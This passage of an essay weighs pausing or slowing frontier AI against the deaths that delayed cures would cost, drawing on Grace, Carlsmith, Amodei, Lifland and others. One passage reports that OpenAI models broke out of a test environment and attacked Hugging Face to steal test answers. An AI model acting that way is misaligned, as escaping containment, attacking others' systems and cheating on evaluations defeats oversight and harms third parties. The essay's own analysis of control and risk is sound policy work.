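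Their remedy also covers more AI than their argument does. They want international control of the chips that run AI, with a limit that might be as low as eight of the best 2024 chips for anyone inspectors aren't monitoring. They would set it low because nobody knows where the danger begins. Such a limit would also stop some models too weak to kill anyone, and the benefits of those models really would be forgone.

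Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues from much less certainty. He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He writes that if someone admits there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by holding AI back, yet opposes holding it back, their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He accepts that delay has downsides for people alive today and leaves civilisation exposed to other dangers for longer. His argument mostly supports having the ability to stop, which he calls building the brakes; when to use them is a separate question.

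### Postponed, except for the people who die waiting

Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that not building a machine that might annihilate humanity deserved at least some consideration. She took a much firmer position in November 2026, writing in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. She considers the stakes of badly designed rules similarly small, because such rules mostly end up slowing things down by accident.

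She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about AI if it is so wonderful. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

A cure that is only postponed for most people is lost to those who die waiting. Of the 62 million people who die each year, a halt costs the lives of however many AI would have saved. Counting only people alive today, and counting every death equally, the halt saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than this:

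**Cut in risk needed = deaths AI would have prevented during the halt ÷ people alive**

| Length of halt | AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths | Half of deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 years | 0.16 points | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 years | 0.8 points | 3.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 50 years | 3.9 points | 19 points | 39 points |

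Grace's claim holds up well for a halt of a year or two, provided the danger is more than slight and the halt reduces it. It doesn't hold for a halt of 50 years. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, about 1.5 billion more people would die during a halt that long, which is too many to call minuscule. The table leaves out future generations, which would favour a longer halt if counted, and any dangers that the halt creates.

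So Grace's second claim, that a halt would end, supports the first. If it is wrong, the first is in trouble too.

### Halts that leave useful AI alone

Many proposals for a halt try to keep the benefits people already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to existing safe applications. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4's training is thought to have taken, and inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

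Most narrow tools fit under this cap. Epoch AI estimates that the version of AlphaFold that won the Nobel Prize took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than a three-hundredth of the cap. But the largest version of ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴, so its makers would have needed special permission. As scientists train bigger models on biological data, more of these models would exceed a cap meant for chatbots.

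*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a version for the United States alone. It starts with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A clinic that relied on a chatbot might even get faster service, because chips that would have trained the next model would be used to answer its questions.

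These exemptions largely meet Newton's demand for clarity about medical devices, and they would also suit Pierson. But they offer nothing to anyone who expects the big cures to come from much stronger general models, which a halt is meant to stop.

### A less careful rival

Delay might also cause a catastrophe. The danger raised most often is that a less careful developer takes the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives this reason against pausing: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Carlsmith also worries about giving ground to such states, though he favours restraint.

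Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, and could steal American models and methods. Weaker American models would give them less to copy. This seems right as long as Chinese companies are behind. The effect would shrink as they caught up, and it doesn't apply to what they invent themselves.

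Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways of holding China back, such as chip controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size allows a delay of some months, but a delay of several years would require China to slow down as well.

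The gap between companies is even smaller, a few months at most. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks one company could pause anyway, conditionally. It would stop research on stronger models, move those researchers to safety work and products, and start again if nobody followed. Little would be lost if the plan failed, because the pause would be short and customers would still get better products. Irving admits that the condition is awkward in practice, because executives would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether competitors were responding, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

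### Computing power in storage

A pause on training stronger models doesn't stop factories from making chips. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as much computing power, and the first model afterwards could be a bigger jump than any before it. Carlsmith calls this build-up an overhang and fears that it could harm a society that has had no chance to adapt. Leicht similarly complains that halting progress only to resume it from a worse position looks like a blunder.

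Governments could limit the chips too. Carlsmith notes that they come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. Ideas are harder to control, and if researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, any chips that escape the limits become more dangerous every year.

Another reply is to allow some progress. Under the AI Futures Project's second option, a company might have to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to serving customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, and publish the code and results of the safety work. That leaves at most 5 percent for building stronger models. Society would get these models gradually, and customers would lose less than under a complete halt. The government would still have to loosen the limits slowly, since lifting them all at once would release any delayed progress suddenly.

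### A pause that nobody ends

Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent. The same worry appears in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title to "if no one builds it, everyone dies." In it, wolajacy argues that progress in AI depends on an enormous flow of investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum, investors would leave, and only the slow improvement of computer chips would remain.

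Everyone now alive will die of something if nobody cures ageing. But they would live out their lives first, and their grandchildren would live too, which is why most people consider extinction much worse.

A single pause is also unlikely to cause both an AI winter and an overhang. Computing power accumulates only if somebody keeps paying for chips, and nobody will if investors have pulled out. A critic can still fear either outcome, or think that one would follow a short pause and the other a long one.

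Past halts have lasted anywhere from months to decades. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The following February, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. By contrast, the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise, and no president ordered an end to the ban until 2025.

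The biologists wanted to resume their work and met to decide how. The flight ban had no such process for ending it, and few people had a strong reason to fight it. Many people would fight a halt to AI, which supports Grace's view. But the test for resuming also matters. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, and experts could argue for decades about whether anyone does.

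### Pandemics and wars in the meantime

While AI is delayed, other disasters can strike that it might have prevented. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a tournament in which specialists on each danger estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 1 percent for engineered diseases, 0.55 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for AI.

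The first two risks together come to about 0.02 percent a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Even if AI would remove both immediately, a year's delay would offset the risk it adds by removing 1/150 of the danger from AI. The specialists may be wrong about all three numbers, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

Disasters short of extinction are much more likely. In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 2 percent. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years. If AI would prevent every death in such a pandemic, each year of delay would lead to an average of 300,000 deaths, which is only about half a percent of the 62 million deaths in an ordinary year.

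AI could also make such disasters more likely. Amodei himself lists bioterrorism among AI's dangers, and a delay would give governments time to prepare for it.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

Employees of the leading AI companies took up these arguments in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July 2026 with 1,171 names on the current version. It begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future. It then warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

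The AI workers described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wanted the option of a pause but were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

Preparing to slow down sacrifices less than any other form of precaution for frontier models, because it postpones no cures. The losses come later, when someone uses the tools for slowing down, and they could use them badly. One of Carlsmith's biggest worries about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power. Whoever could slow every AI company in the world would also be well placed to decide who got the strongest models.

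### What to do with the extra time

In September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed when he said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He begins with the benefits of AI, which he believes could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago.

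Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. And OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The attack did little harm, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

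He had thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time". The models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks another year or two of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

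If the cures Amodei expects would halve the number of deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 62 million deaths that they could have prevented. By the table's measure, the delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. Someone who believes that the extra time would "greatly" reduce a serious risk can accept that, but someone who thinks the risk is under 0.8 percent to begin with can't, because no delay could lower it by that much.

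The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also asked what a pause would be for. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, argued for one on Patel's show in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better frontier algorithms until their security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) are good enough to continue.

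Christiano expects that a very powerful model held back for safety reasons might leak or be stolen. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan of hurrying to AGI and pausing only then, since a thief would ignore the pause. The risk also suggests that companies should secure their computers before they build such a model. Testers can check that security by trying to break in. Nobody has an equally good test for alignment, so a pause that lasts until alignment is ready has no obvious end.

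Christiano puts the chance of losing control of AI in the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. If losing control meant that everyone died, a one-year pause that cut a 10 percent risk to 9 percent would save more lives than the delay would lose, even if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived at once and prevented every death. The reduction would have to be permanent, not just a postponement of the risk.

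### What Anthropic gave up

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed itself down a little. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the measures:

- Anthropic put back pretraining of its next generation of models, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.
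- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, and some launches slipped as a result.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones.

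Anthropic delayed training its next model because it wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay.

Amodei describes the delay as a loss to Anthropic's position in the race. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. These losses fall on the company and its shareholders, who had invested $81 billion in it less than two weeks before. Customers lose less, because they can buy from a competitor while they wait.

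Patients probably lose even less. Lifland's group estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. If the strongest medical benefits depend on the same capabilities, those benefits also arrive only a few days late. The group suspects that its model slightly understates the effect on capabilities, and the estimate doesn't cover the staff transfers.

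Nolan reports that in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated an internal research model that had taken part and blocked its researchers from using it. OpenAI said it had never meant to release the model, so the public lost no product, though the company may have lost some research.

### Months, a year or two, or many years

Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that they can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, and it matters because the whole case for a short delay depends on safety being achievable.

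The November essay proposes that Congress pass a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let outsiders test it, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government would block models that crossed certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a company could not use it to develop the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

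The public loses little directly from this waiting period, because a company can still sell the model to a hospital in the meantime. But the wait also gains less time than Amodei wanted in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

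If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait almost six months after each model to gain a year, and about a year to gain two. Lifland similarly estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would put off the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

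Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one. His group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. They think that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. They want an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and they would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

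Part of their programme would allow more risk than "very small" suggests. Lifland and colleagues' ideal rule for American companies is a cap on risk enforced by outside assessors, and their example is less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and three such companies together would have a 30 percent chance. The figure is only an example, but even people who want many years of caution would apparently consider accepting some risk for the sake of progress.

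How long a slowdown should last depends on how great the risk from AI is and how much of it the extra time removes. Suppose that AI would have prevented half of all deaths during a ten-year slowdown, and that losing control of it would kill everyone. If the risk of losing control is 75 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure, the slowdown would have to remove about a twentieth of that risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is 5 percent, it would have to remove nearly four fifths.
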